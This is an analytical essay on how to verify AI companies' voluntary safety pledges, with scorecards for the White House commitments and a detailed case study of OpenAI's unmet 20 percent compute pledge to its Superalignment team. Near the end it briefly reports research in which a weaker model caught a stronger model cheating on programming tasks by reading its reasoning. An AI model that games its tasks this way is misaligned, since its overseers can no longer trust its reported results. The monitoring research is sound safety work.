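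The table shows each company's overall score and its points on the two promises that matter most here, research on societal risks and marking AI-made content. "Default" means the company received the points because its main models did not produce images or sound.

| Company | Overall score | Research (out of 4) | Marking content (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 3 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2 | 4 (default) |
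| Google | 76.7% | 4 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 3 | 4 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 3 | 4 (1 by default) |
| Meta | 66.7% | 3 | 4 |
| IBM | 53.3% | 2 | 4 (default) |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 1 | 4 (default) |
| Salesforce | 50.0% | 3 | 4 (default) |
| Cohere | 43.3% | 2 | 4 (default) |
| Adobe | 36.7% | 1 | 4 |
| Inflection | 36.7% | 2 | 4 (default) |
| Palantir | 36.7% | 2 | 4 (default) |
| Scale AI | 36.7% | 1 | 4 (default) |
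| Stability AI | 36.7% | 1 | 3 |
| Apple | 13.3% | 2 | 0 |

The published paper gives the average as 54 percent in its abstract and 53.3 percent in its results, while the company scores it lists average 52.5 percent. The average for protecting model weights differs more, appearing as both 17 and 22.9 percent. That gap equals the effect of giving Palantir three points. A table in the longer version gives Palantir those points by default because it does not develop frontier models, but the main text lists its score as zero. The decision about whether the promise applied to Palantir therefore changed the average by almost six percentage points.

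Marking content had the highest average, 92.2 percent. Public reporting averaged about 64 percent, research on societal risks about 55 percent and sharing information about 53 percent. Red-teaming and helping with society's greatest challenges each averaged about 35 percent, and encouraging outsiders to report weaknesses about 34 percent. Some of these lower averages have to be calculated from the individual indicators.

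The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the July signers' business practices better. Alternatively, the large AI developers in that group may have scored higher because they publish more documents.

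The average score for marking content is high partly because eight of the fourteen companies with full credit got it without marking anything, as the promise did not apply to their main models. The other eight of the sixteen companies averaged about 84 percent, which was still higher than the average for any other promise.

The research scores need even more careful interpretation. The first indicator was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, meaning it named such a team and gave it enough resources and authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. Twelve companies passed on advancing AI safety research, ten on privacy and eleven on protecting children.

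None of the four indicators measures whether a company *prioritised* research. To earn a pass for safety research, a company only had to produce some research or build tools for adding safeguards or testing safety. OpenAI passed because of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for managing dangerous capabilities that is not obviously research. Larkfield would pass both before and after halving its research budget.

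The four indicators also left out research on bias, which was part of the promise, because Wang and colleagues took them from the explanatory paragraph and not from the promise's title. Adobe's survey of bias and fairness received no credit, although it was close to what the companies had promised.

### Counting silence as failure

A company that had done the work but published no evidence of it got a zero, the same score as a company that had done nothing, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, committed the companies to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven without publishing any evidence.

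They defended the choice on the grounds that the companies had made the promises publicly and had said they supported transparency. The choice also let any company raise its own score by publishing more. This is a good reason to use the scores as a ranking of public accountability, but it doesn't justify treating a zero as proof that a company broke its word.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction for some promises than for others. Companies have a security reason not to describe how they protect their model weights, and eleven scored zero on that promise. They have much less reason to hide research on discrimination, since researchers usually want to publish and the findings are useful to others. If a company says nothing about such research for two years, that is fair evidence that it did little, though it could rebut this with a short list of projects.

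The method could also overstate a company's effort. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Ignoring journalism had a similar effect. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, repeats a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. One whistleblower said that staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. A method limited to company documents will almost never find such direct evidence about effort.

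The same article shows that careful people can disagree even about a yes-or-no question. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who report flaws excluded flaws in its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI the point for covering flaws in its models, citing its 2023 announcement of the scheme. OpenAI may have changed the rules, and an evaluator would have to read the rules for each period to find out.

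Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the promises, though often weakly. The average score of about half looks worse, mainly because the study required public evidence for each part of a promise, while he asked whether the companies' conduct could fit the loose wording.

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future promises. The first is to state the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. The second is to fit the promise to the company, or to its role in the industry, so that a company that doesn't make images gets no credit for marking them. The third is to let the public verify the result, for example by having each company publish a report six months after signing. The report should make clear what the company did that it would not have done without the promise.

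The third recommendation would probably help most with promises already in force, because a company can report on a vague promise without renegotiating it. Anthropic has a similar web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it took. But companies write such reports themselves, and Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with companies' accounts. Meta, for instance, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, which anyone could already read.

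### Asking the companies directly

Another method is to ask companies what they have done. In February 2024, twenty technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference to combat the deceptive use of AI in elections. The accord's eight pledges included flagging deepfakes and removing deceptive content when needed. The Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that the pledges were voluntary and "entirely unenforceable".

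The institute followed up on 18 December 2024 by writing to companies that had signed the accord. It asked those that had also signed the White House promises about both. Companies were to list specific actions under each numbered promise, with links to supporting material, and reply by 16 January 2025.

The replies the institute published vary widely. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, answered within hours but mainly pointed to an update on its election work. Arm, a chip designer, sent one paragraph about its work on content provenance. Google addressed the White House promises by number. Amazon answered twelve days late and did not follow the numbering, so readers have to work out which promise each action was meant to fulfil.

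For the elections accord, the Brennan Center rated how substantive and complete each company's claims were, according to its methodology appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It assumed the claims were true and looked only at the companies' replies and the pages they linked to. This approach can uncover work that a company never announced. But it favours companies with good writers, and a false or exaggerated claim could earn a high rating if it was detailed enough.

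In its main article, the Brennan Center found that several signers had provided evidence of progress. Companies had earlier chances to report, on the accord's website and in reply to an inquiry from Senator Mark Warner. The center thought the substantive answers were valuable because many governments had not required companies to account for their actions.

Wang and colleagues gave companies credit only after finding a document, while the Brennan Center accepted what companies told it. Yet both reviews relied on the companies for their evidence, and neither measured how much a company had spent or whether its effort was rising or falling. The accord was of little help to reviewers. An article in Just Security called its commitments an "admirable start" but criticised their lack of concrete benchmarks.

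In a June 2026 open letter published by Verified Voting (2026), campaigners were still asking companies for periodic transparency reports. They also asked companies to commit to the accord for future elections. They accepted that some companies might already have suitable policies, but wrote that "policies are not enough" unless companies put them into effect.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks from technology, uses expert judgement instead. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of specialists grades companies on their public documents and their answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, no company received more than a C+. Experts can recognise shallow research that would pass a yes-or-no test. But the grades also cover things like governance and risk assessment, so a low grade doesn't show that a company neglected a particular research promise.

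### The proposal to spend a third on safety

Bengio and his co-authors also called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. If a company adopted this target, outsiders could check whether it had met it, provided that the company published both its total AI research budget and the part it spent on safety.

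No major developer appears to publish both numbers. Publicly traded companies report their total research and development spending, but that total can include work on phones, warehouses or advertising software, and it doesn't show safety spending separately. So an outsider can't tell whether a company meets the proposal or falls short by a factor of ten.

Even with both numbers, people would argue about what belongs in the safety budget. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it safer, but it is also part of making a product businesses will buy. Larkfield's relabelled budget would pass the one-third test at 34 percent, even though its deception researchers still had only $20 million. The company would have to list what it counted before anyone could trust the percentage.

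### A scorecard for Amazon's research promise

Amazon's promise to prioritise research on societal risks is a useful test case because readers can compare the company's reply to the Brennan Center with the documents that Wang and colleagues collected. Their scorecard covers the first eighteen months of the promise, to January 2025.

| Measure | Evidence | How confident it allows one to be |
|---|---|---|
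| Spending | Amazon said it continued to invest, but gave no amount | Not at all, about the size of the effort |
| Computing power | No figure in Amazon's reply | Not at all |
| Staff | It described training employees on fairness and privacy, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence of an empowered trust and safety team | Slightly, since silence about a team is weak evidence that none exists |
| Publications | Public research on privacy and security in generative AI | Very, that some research took place; slightly, about how much |
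| Tools | Tools for adding safeguards, preventing harmful content and testing safety | Very, that they exist; slightly, that Amazon built them because of the promise |
| Tests of its own models | It reported testing for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism | Fairly, that it studied some societal risks, though testing a product is not quite research |
| Its own account | A general reply that did not address the research promise separately | Slightly, because nobody verified it |

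The output measures show that Amazon did some relevant research, but not whether the effort was more than token for a company of its size. Its score of three out of four for this promise doesn't show that either, because a far smaller effort could have earned the same.

It would therefore be unfair to say that Amazon broke this promise, though it is too early to say that the company kept it. There is also no evidence of a cut that Amazon should have to explain. A critic could learn more by asking how many researchers and how much computing power Amazon assigned to societal risks in July 2023 and assigns today, and by asking for the same figures for something it openly treats as a priority. Security would be a suitable comparison, because Schrantz calls it "a priority across our company" in the reply.

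## Worked example: OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of its compute to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. This was more specific than Amazon's promise to prioritise research, which never said how much the company would spend. But OpenAI's promise was still hard to check, because it didn't say how it would count the compute or when it would provide it.

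### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, to work on making superintelligent AI systems follow human intent. The company said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and lower on the page it repeated the pledge with a period added, "over the next four years". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes a post by Leike saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

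The words "to date" limit the promise to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more chips. But OpenAI did not say how much compute that was, or whether "secured" covered chips it had ordered or reserved but not yet received. Reporters read the phrase differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described the base as "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI would give 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which could include chips due to arrive as late as 2027.

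OpenAI also set no schedule. It might have meant to give the researchers a fifth of its machines for all four years, starting on the first day, or to give them a fixed amount of computing power gradually, with most of it near the end.

The announcement was also vague about who would receive the compute. Its opening paragraph pairs the 20 percent with the new team, but OpenAI later calls the team its "chief basic research bet" and says it expects "many teams to contribute". OpenAI named nobody, inside or outside the company, to count the compute or report the total.

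### What the team reportedly received

Ten months later, days after OpenAI disbanded the team, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). The article cites about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never got close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Senior staff routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

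The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Some may also have had a grievance. But Leike, who had just resigned, said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the basic complaint has a named source.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and lost his influence once Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. The disagreement affects the explanation for the shortfall but not its size.

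In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its resources at between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". OpenAI disputed a related claim that it had kept its better hardware for work that made money. The Substack writer thezvi quotes the main passage in *OpenAI #16*, and Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) also covers the investigation.

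Some of the four may also have spoken to Fortune, so the two reports may not be independent. Researchers know which chips they used better than how many the whole company had, and the percentage depends on both. Still, their estimate would have to be off by a factor of ten or more for the true share to be 20 percent.

The New Yorker reported that the promised compute could be worth more than a billion dollars. If 20 percent was worth a billion, 1 to 2 percent of the same base was worth $50 million to $100 million. That is well above a token amount for a team that had about 25 people at the end, but it is only 5 to 10 percent of what OpenAI announced. Counting papers would not have revealed the shortfall, since the team still published research in December 2023 on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one.

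The 1 to 2 percent is also a share of a different total. OpenAI had promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while The New Yorker's sources gave a share of "the company's compute". Tech Brew reported that the team got "around 1%–2%" but did not say what total that was a share of. If OpenAI bought many more chips in those ten months, 1 percent of its compute in 2024 was more computing power than 1 percent of the 2023 amount.

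### Three schedules and what each required

According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team which of three schedules OpenAI meant. It could have been "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

To compare the three readings, call the compute OpenAI had secured in July 2023 100 units, and call one unit running for a year a unit-year. Under "20% each year", the researchers have 20 units running continuously, or 80 unit-years over the four years. Under "5% a year", they have 5 units running, or 20 unit-years. The back-loaded schedule also totals 20 unit-years, but the researchers get only 3 to 6 of them in the first three years and would need 14 to 17 in the last. The first reading of "20%" therefore gives them four times as much computing as either of the others.

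Over the first ten months, the schedules require about 16.7, 4.2, and 0.8 to 1.7 unit-years. The amount the team received depends on the size of OpenAI's whole fleet of chips. If the fleet stayed at 100 units, a share of 1 to 2 percent gave the team 0.8 to 1.7 unit-years. The larger fleet sizes in the table are assumed averages over the ten months, not reported figures.

| Schedule | Required in ten months | Fleet of 100 units: team gets 0.8–1.7 | Fleet of 200 units: team gets 1.7–3.3 | Fleet of 300 units: team gets 2.5–5.0 |
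|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent each year | 16.7 | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| 5 percent a year | 4.2 | Broken | Broken | Met only if the share was about 1.7 percent or more |
| Back-loaded, 1–2 percent at first | 0.8–1.7 | Met | Met | Met |

On the first schedule, growth in OpenAI's fleet could not have been enough to keep the promise. Even with a 2 percent share for the team, the fleet would have had to average 1,000 units, ten times its size in July 2023. On the second schedule, it would have had to average 250 units with a 2 percent share, or 500 with a 1 percent share. Both averages would have required rapid growth, since a fleet that grew steadily from 100 to 300 units over the period would have averaged only 200. If the 1 to 2 percent is a share of the number of chips, a team with the oldest chips got less computing power than that share suggests.

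OpenAI could object that the first year had two months left. But if the fleet had stayed at 100 units, the team would have needed 110 to 115 units throughout those two months to reach 20 unit-years by July 2024, more than all the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. To catch up on the 5 percent schedule, the team would have needed 20 to 25 units.

The first schedule is the most natural reading. "Dedicating" a fifth of the machines to a team suggests the team can use them from about the time it starts work. The best argument for 5 percent a year is an analogy with money. Someone who dedicates 20 percent of her savings to a cause over four years promises to spend that sum once, not every year. But she can still spend unused savings the next year, while computing time used on another project can't be recovered. The comparison would be fairer if much of what OpenAI had "secured" was prepaid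 credit that it could use at any time, which is one reason the missing definition matters.

The back-loaded schedule is harder to defend. Nothing in the announcement, which OpenAI also used to recruit the researchers, suggests that they would wait three years for most of their compute. By the fourth year, OpenAI's hardware from July 2023 would also be old, so the company would be providing most of the promised compute when doing so cost it the least.

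### OpenAI's reply to the senators

In a letter of 22 July, five senators questioned Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources to research on AI safety", and what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving one. They also left out the words "secured to date" and asked about AI safety in general, which made it easier for OpenAI to reply about a broader promise than the one it had made.

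Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI said it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. It also told the senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The next day, Altman wrote in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* that the 20 percent was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

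Critics objected that OpenAI had widened the pledge after failing to keep it. OpenAI can fairly reply that the pledge was never limited to the new team, since it wrote in 2023 that many teams would contribute. But it expected them to contribute to superintelligence alignment. In the same announcement, it called the new team's work "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. A reader in July 2023 would not have expected the existing work to count towards the 20 percent.

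The change could make the promise much easier to keep. Suppose OpenAI's safety work already used 15 of the 100 units in July 2023, an invented figure. Under the original wording, the company would have had to give superintelligence alignment 20 units on top of those 15. Under the 2024 wording, it could have kept the promise by adding 5 units to any kind of safety work. It could also have kept it without adding any units, by relabelling some product testing as safety, as Larkfield did.

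Altman's "multiple years" is looser than "the next four years" and removes the only date in the pledge. But his version is more demanding in one way, because it refers to "the computing resources" without limiting them to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the fleet doubled to 200 units, the company would have to dedicate 40. He was probably just writing loosely, but a critic who quotes his post will be asking for a different amount from one who quotes the announcement.

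### Testimony and figures from 2026

Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in 2026, and in May his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on another of OpenAI's safety teams. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she said the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. Asked about the huge amounts of computing power that AI development requires, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

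Her testimony supports the claim that OpenAI's priorities had changed, but in the newspaper's account she gave no figure for the Superalignment team's compute. She also placed the decision to disband the team at the end of 2024, about seven months later than Fortune did, so her memory of events outside her own team may be inexact.

A 20 percent figure that is easy to confuse with the pledge appeared in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported how much computing OpenAI's new checks on its models' behaviour require. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 percent is measured against the computing used by the model activity that OpenAI monitors, and is not a fifth of the company's chips, budget or researchers. If the monitored activity used a tenth of OpenAI's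 compute, monitoring would add about 2 percent to the total. OpenAI could reasonably count some of this towards the 2023 pledge, because it said then that the work would include scaling up new methods for deployment, but it would have to give the amount as a share of the 2023 base.

OpenAI has also begun to publish figures on its researchers' labour. According to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), the workweeks they documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026. This figure doesn't measure compute in 2023 or 2024, but it shows that OpenAI can sort its research by subject and measure the amount, so it could presumably do the same for computing time.

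### Whether OpenAI broke the promise

On the natural reading, OpenAI broke its promise within the first year. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous people, but they agree with one another and with Leike, and the shortfall is too large for a modest error to explain. Alignment work by other teams could make up the shortfall only if it had used another 18 to 19 units in total, at least nine times as much as the team OpenAI called its chief bet. OpenAI could rebut the charge by publishing its compute allocations for those ten months.

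OpenAI probably fell short on the 5 percent schedule as well, though that depends on how fast its computing fleet grew. It would be fair to call that a likely breach and ask the company for the size of the fleet.

On the back-loaded schedule, OpenAI was not late in May 2024 and is not late now, because the four years end in July 2027. The fourth year, when the researchers were due most of their compute, would have shown whether OpenAI kept to that schedule, but it disbanded the team in the first year. Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI never had such a plan. According to the New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute later, she could have told him to wait.

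OpenAI could still say that other teams will use the full 20 unit-years by July 2027. That would be easy to achieve. If the fleet averaged 2,000 units in the final year, twenty times its size in 2023, the remaining 14 to 17 unit-years would take less than 1 percent of that year's computing power.

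## Judging whether a disbanded safety team means an abandoned promise

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team ten months into a four-year pledge. Critics took this as a sign that the company had abandoned the promise, while OpenAI said it was moving the researchers into its main research group. Contract law has a rule for such disputes, because a party sometimes acts on its intention to break a promise long before the promise is due.

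### Repudiation by conduct

A party can repudiate a contract without saying anything. Under section 250 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, repudiation can be "a voluntary affirmative act which renders the obligor unable or apparently unable to perform", where the obligor is the party that owes the performance. In one of the drafters' examples, a man who has agreed to sell land at the end of July contracts in May to sell it to someone else. The first buyer can call this a breach without waiting until July. In another, an employee due to start work within days boards a ship for a voyage around the world.

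An act counts as repudiation only if it is voluntary, so a company does not repudiate a research pledge just because its researchers resign. Expressing doubt is not enough either, so a seller who says he isn't sure he can perform, and won't unless the law makes him, has not repudiated. The buyer may still have grounds to demand an assurance that he will perform, which section 251 allows for contracts of every kind.

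A UCC comment published with the D.C. Council's *§ 28:2-610* states the rule more broadly, to also include an action that "demonstrates a clear determination not to continue with performance". This version suits AI companies better because almost no reorganisation makes safety research impossible for a company with billions of dollars, which can nearly always hire another team.

Repudiation matters most for pledges with no deadline, because a critic might otherwise have to wait many years to call them broken. If the company's conduct shows that it has given up on the pledge, the critic can call that a breach immediately.

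Whether a promise has been abandoned can depend heavily on what it specified. In 2010 EPAC, a printing company, agreed to print textbooks for the publisher John Wiley for five years, mainly on a particular system in Edison, New Jersey. In 2012 it sold that system for $40 million to another printer, which went on printing Wiley's books at the same plant. EPAC later sued Wiley for ordering too few books from it, arguing that it could still have printed them in California or Mexico. A New York appeal court rejected the claim in *EPAC Tech., Inc. v John Wiley & Sons, Inc* (2024). Justice Oing explained that EPAC had repudiated the contract by selling the equipment it had promised to use, even though somebody else could do the work.

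Sullivan also wrote the opinion in the other case, *Taylor v. Johnston* (1975), which was about a racehorse. H. B. Taylor had reserved the stallion Fleet Nasrullah to breed in 1966 with two of his mares. In October 1965 the owners sold the horse for $1 million, shipped him to Kentucky and told Taylor he was "released" from his reservations. When Taylor's lawyer objected, they arranged for the breeding to take place in Kentucky. But the stallion's new shareholders had priority, and Taylor's agent tried for weeks to book a date but never got one that held. Taylor gave up in June and used another stallion.

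The California Supreme Court held that the owners had repudiated the contracts in October but had retracted the repudiation by making the new arrangement. Putting Taylor behind the shareholders caused delay and doubt, but the breeding was still possible and there was time left to do it. Safety researchers who keep their project but have to wait behind product teams for computing time are in a similar position. They may have good reason to complain that the company is making too little effort, but not yet that it has abandoned its promise.

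The lack of a deadline can also help the company. Oing discusses an earlier dispute in which a firm had agreed to look for deals for a reinsurer, then sold its assets and closed. The agreement did not set a period for the search, so the judges could not say without a trial whether the firm had repudiated it. An AI company could likewise argue that it had promised to start research, not to continue it indefinitely. OpenAI could not easily argue this about Superalignment, because it had set a four-year period.

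### The end of the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI. Jan Leike, the other, resigned within days. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes Leike as writing on 17 May that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He also complained about the compute shortfall. Sutskever made no such criticism and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

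OpenAI then told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They promised rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean that the company would focus much more on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe. If so, OpenAI was changing its research priorities as well as reorganising its staff, since it had created the team to work on those future models.

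OpenAI also made its co-founder John Schulman the new scientific lead for the remaining alignment work, but he left that August for Anthropic, where Leike had already gone. Later that month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Kokotajlo had himself resigned after losing trust in the company's leaders, so his estimate is not neutral. But if it is roughly right, much of the expertise left OpenAI rather than moving to its other teams.

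### The case for moving safety staff into the main research groups

Breaking up a safety team can be sensible. The Information reported that several AI safety experts thought separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them" dynamic. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can suggest changes while there is still time to make them. A separate team may see the model only when it is nearly finished, and other teams may ignore the methods the safety team develops.

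According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), Google and Meta had also spread out their safety and responsibility staff, and the companies all said this work should happen throughout the organisation. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in executives' decisions. The Information added that OpenAI's new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman. A new safety committee to advise the board consisted of Altman and three other directors.

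The defence is strongest for work on current products, such as testing a chatbot before release, because the product team needs the results. It is weaker for research that may not be useful for years, because a manager with a launch next month has little reason to spare people for a problem that today's models don't have. A company could address this by giving the scattered researchers their own budget and a leader who can refuse to lend them out, and it could easily say if it had done so.

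### Other teams that companies have broken up

Whether a break-up threatens a promise depends on whether the team was working to keep one.

| Team | What happened | Public pledge it served |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI, Meta | In November 2023 Meta split up the team and moved most of its staff to the group building generative AI products | The White House promise to prioritise research on societal risks, which named no team |
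| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI divided his staff among other teams | Apparently none that named it; it advised on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AI as capable as people |
| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | By February 2026 OpenAI had moved its seven employees to other teams | Only the company's general mission |
| Preparedness, OpenAI | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Seoul commitment to measure severe risks |

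Meta broke up its team only four months after making the White House promise. That looks bad, but Meta promised to prioritise research, which it could have done with any arrangement of staff. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for such research, but their yes-or-no scores can't show whether the work shrank after the break-up.

Accounts of the Mission Alignment team's job differ. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the story, said OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* added that the team was supposed to keep the company's internal operations consistent with that mission. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, instead described the team as working to make AI systems safe, trustworthy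 and aligned with human values.

According to the first two accounts, the team explained and monitored the company's purpose, and no specific pledge depended on it. According to Ropek's account, the team might have done some of the research that OpenAI had promised in 2023, though a team of seven could not have done much of it. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

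Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team is itself in dispute. On 17 August, Dent (2026) relayed the Financial Times report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. A spokesperson then told ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026) updated her article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, to include the denial.

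The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had moved senior staff to existing teams to handle cyber and biological risks. OpenAI could make that change, keep one person in charge and still say the team existed. Outsiders need to know who now runs the tests and whether that person can delay a launch, and they learn little about either by arguing over the word "team".

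### Three questions, in order

1. Was the team the named means of keeping the pledge? If the company announced the two together, it should have to show where the work went. EPAC lost on this point alone, but Wiley had bargained for a particular printing system. The public mainly wants the research done and cares less about who does it, so a break-up should not settle the matter. If the pledge named no team, the break-up is only a reason to look further.
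2. Did the budget, leader, agenda and publications continue elsewhere? The budget and agenda matter most. A healthy project can lose its leader, and OpenAI's Preparedness team carried on after the company moved its founding head to another research job in 2024, a change that Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Publications are easy to find but often appear months after the research, so it is worth checking who wrote them and when they did the work.
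3. Did the company say so at the time? If it names a new leader and budget on the day of the break-up, outsiders can check both later. An explanation that comes after months of criticism is worth less, because by then the company has had time to look for existing work that fits the promise. The stallion's owners took 23 days to announce their new arrangement, which was soon enough for the court.

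If the company named the team as its way of keeping the pledge, and neither the team's budget nor its agenda clearly continued after it was disbanded, it is fair to call the pledge abandoned. If the work has a new leader, resources and recent results, the company has only reorganised, even if it explained the change badly. When the evidence is mixed or missing, a critic should ask the company before reaching a verdict.

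### Superalignment: the promise as made was probably abandoned

OpenAI announced its pledge of 20 percent of compute together with the Superalignment team, its chief bet. That came close to naming the team as the means of keeping the pledge, so once it disbanded the team, OpenAI had to show that the work continued.

The evidence on whether the work continued is mixed. Both leaders left the company, and so did Schulman. OpenAI has not published a budget for the work that followed. But some of the research continued. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and Leo Gao, who had helped write the team's December 2023 paper on controlling a stronger model with a weaker one, published a related study with other OpenAI researchers. They found that a weaker model could often catch a stronger one cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. In November 2025 the two also helped write an OpenAI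 paper on training small models whose inner workings are easier to understand.

These papers are better evidence than one OpenAI published in June 2024, three weeks after the break-up, on finding recognisable concepts inside GPT-4. Sutskever and Leike, who co-wrote that paper, had already left, so they must have done their part before OpenAI disbanded the team.

Two years of papers show that OpenAI did not give up alignment research. They don't show how much it was doing, since the company may also have done work it never published. We also can't tell whether the surviving research was as good as what the original team would have produced with the promised compute, because the later papers can't be compared with experiments that were never run. Kahn's source said the compute shortage had already held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

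OpenAI said at the time that the researchers would join its broader research group. It explained what would happen to the 20 percent most clearly more than ten weeks later, when it gave the senators a wider version of the pledge. Under the *Restatement*, a party that will perform only on terms beyond the contract has repudiated it, generally even if it was honestly mistaken about the terms. By the same reasoning, OpenAI did not revive its original promise by offering to keep a looser one.

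OpenAI therefore probably abandoned its July 2023 pledge to put a large, definite amount of compute into controlling superintelligent AI, even though it kept studying the subject. Abandoning it would be a breach even on the back-loaded schedule, under which nothing was overdue yet in May 2024.

The verdict is only probable because it depends partly on what OpenAI's leaders intended. Murati's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic is the most direct evidence, but it is second-hand. If she said it only to a colleague, a strict court would not treat it as a repudiation in itself, because the *Restatement* requires a statement to the person who is owed the performance. OpenAI's leaders might have disbanded the team mainly because both people running it had left. Former members could say more, but their silence would prove little, because Kahn reports that departing employees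 had to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares for criticising the company. Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI was changing those terms.

### Preparedness: no abandonment so far

The Preparedness team is a different case, even if the Financial Times was right about the reorganisation. OpenAI set up the team to evaluate models for catastrophic risks before release. The December 2023 first version of its Preparedness Framework assigned much of the technical work to the team, so critics can fairly ask who does it now. But the framework's main promise is to test models against thresholds and apply safeguards, which several groups can do as well as a single team can.

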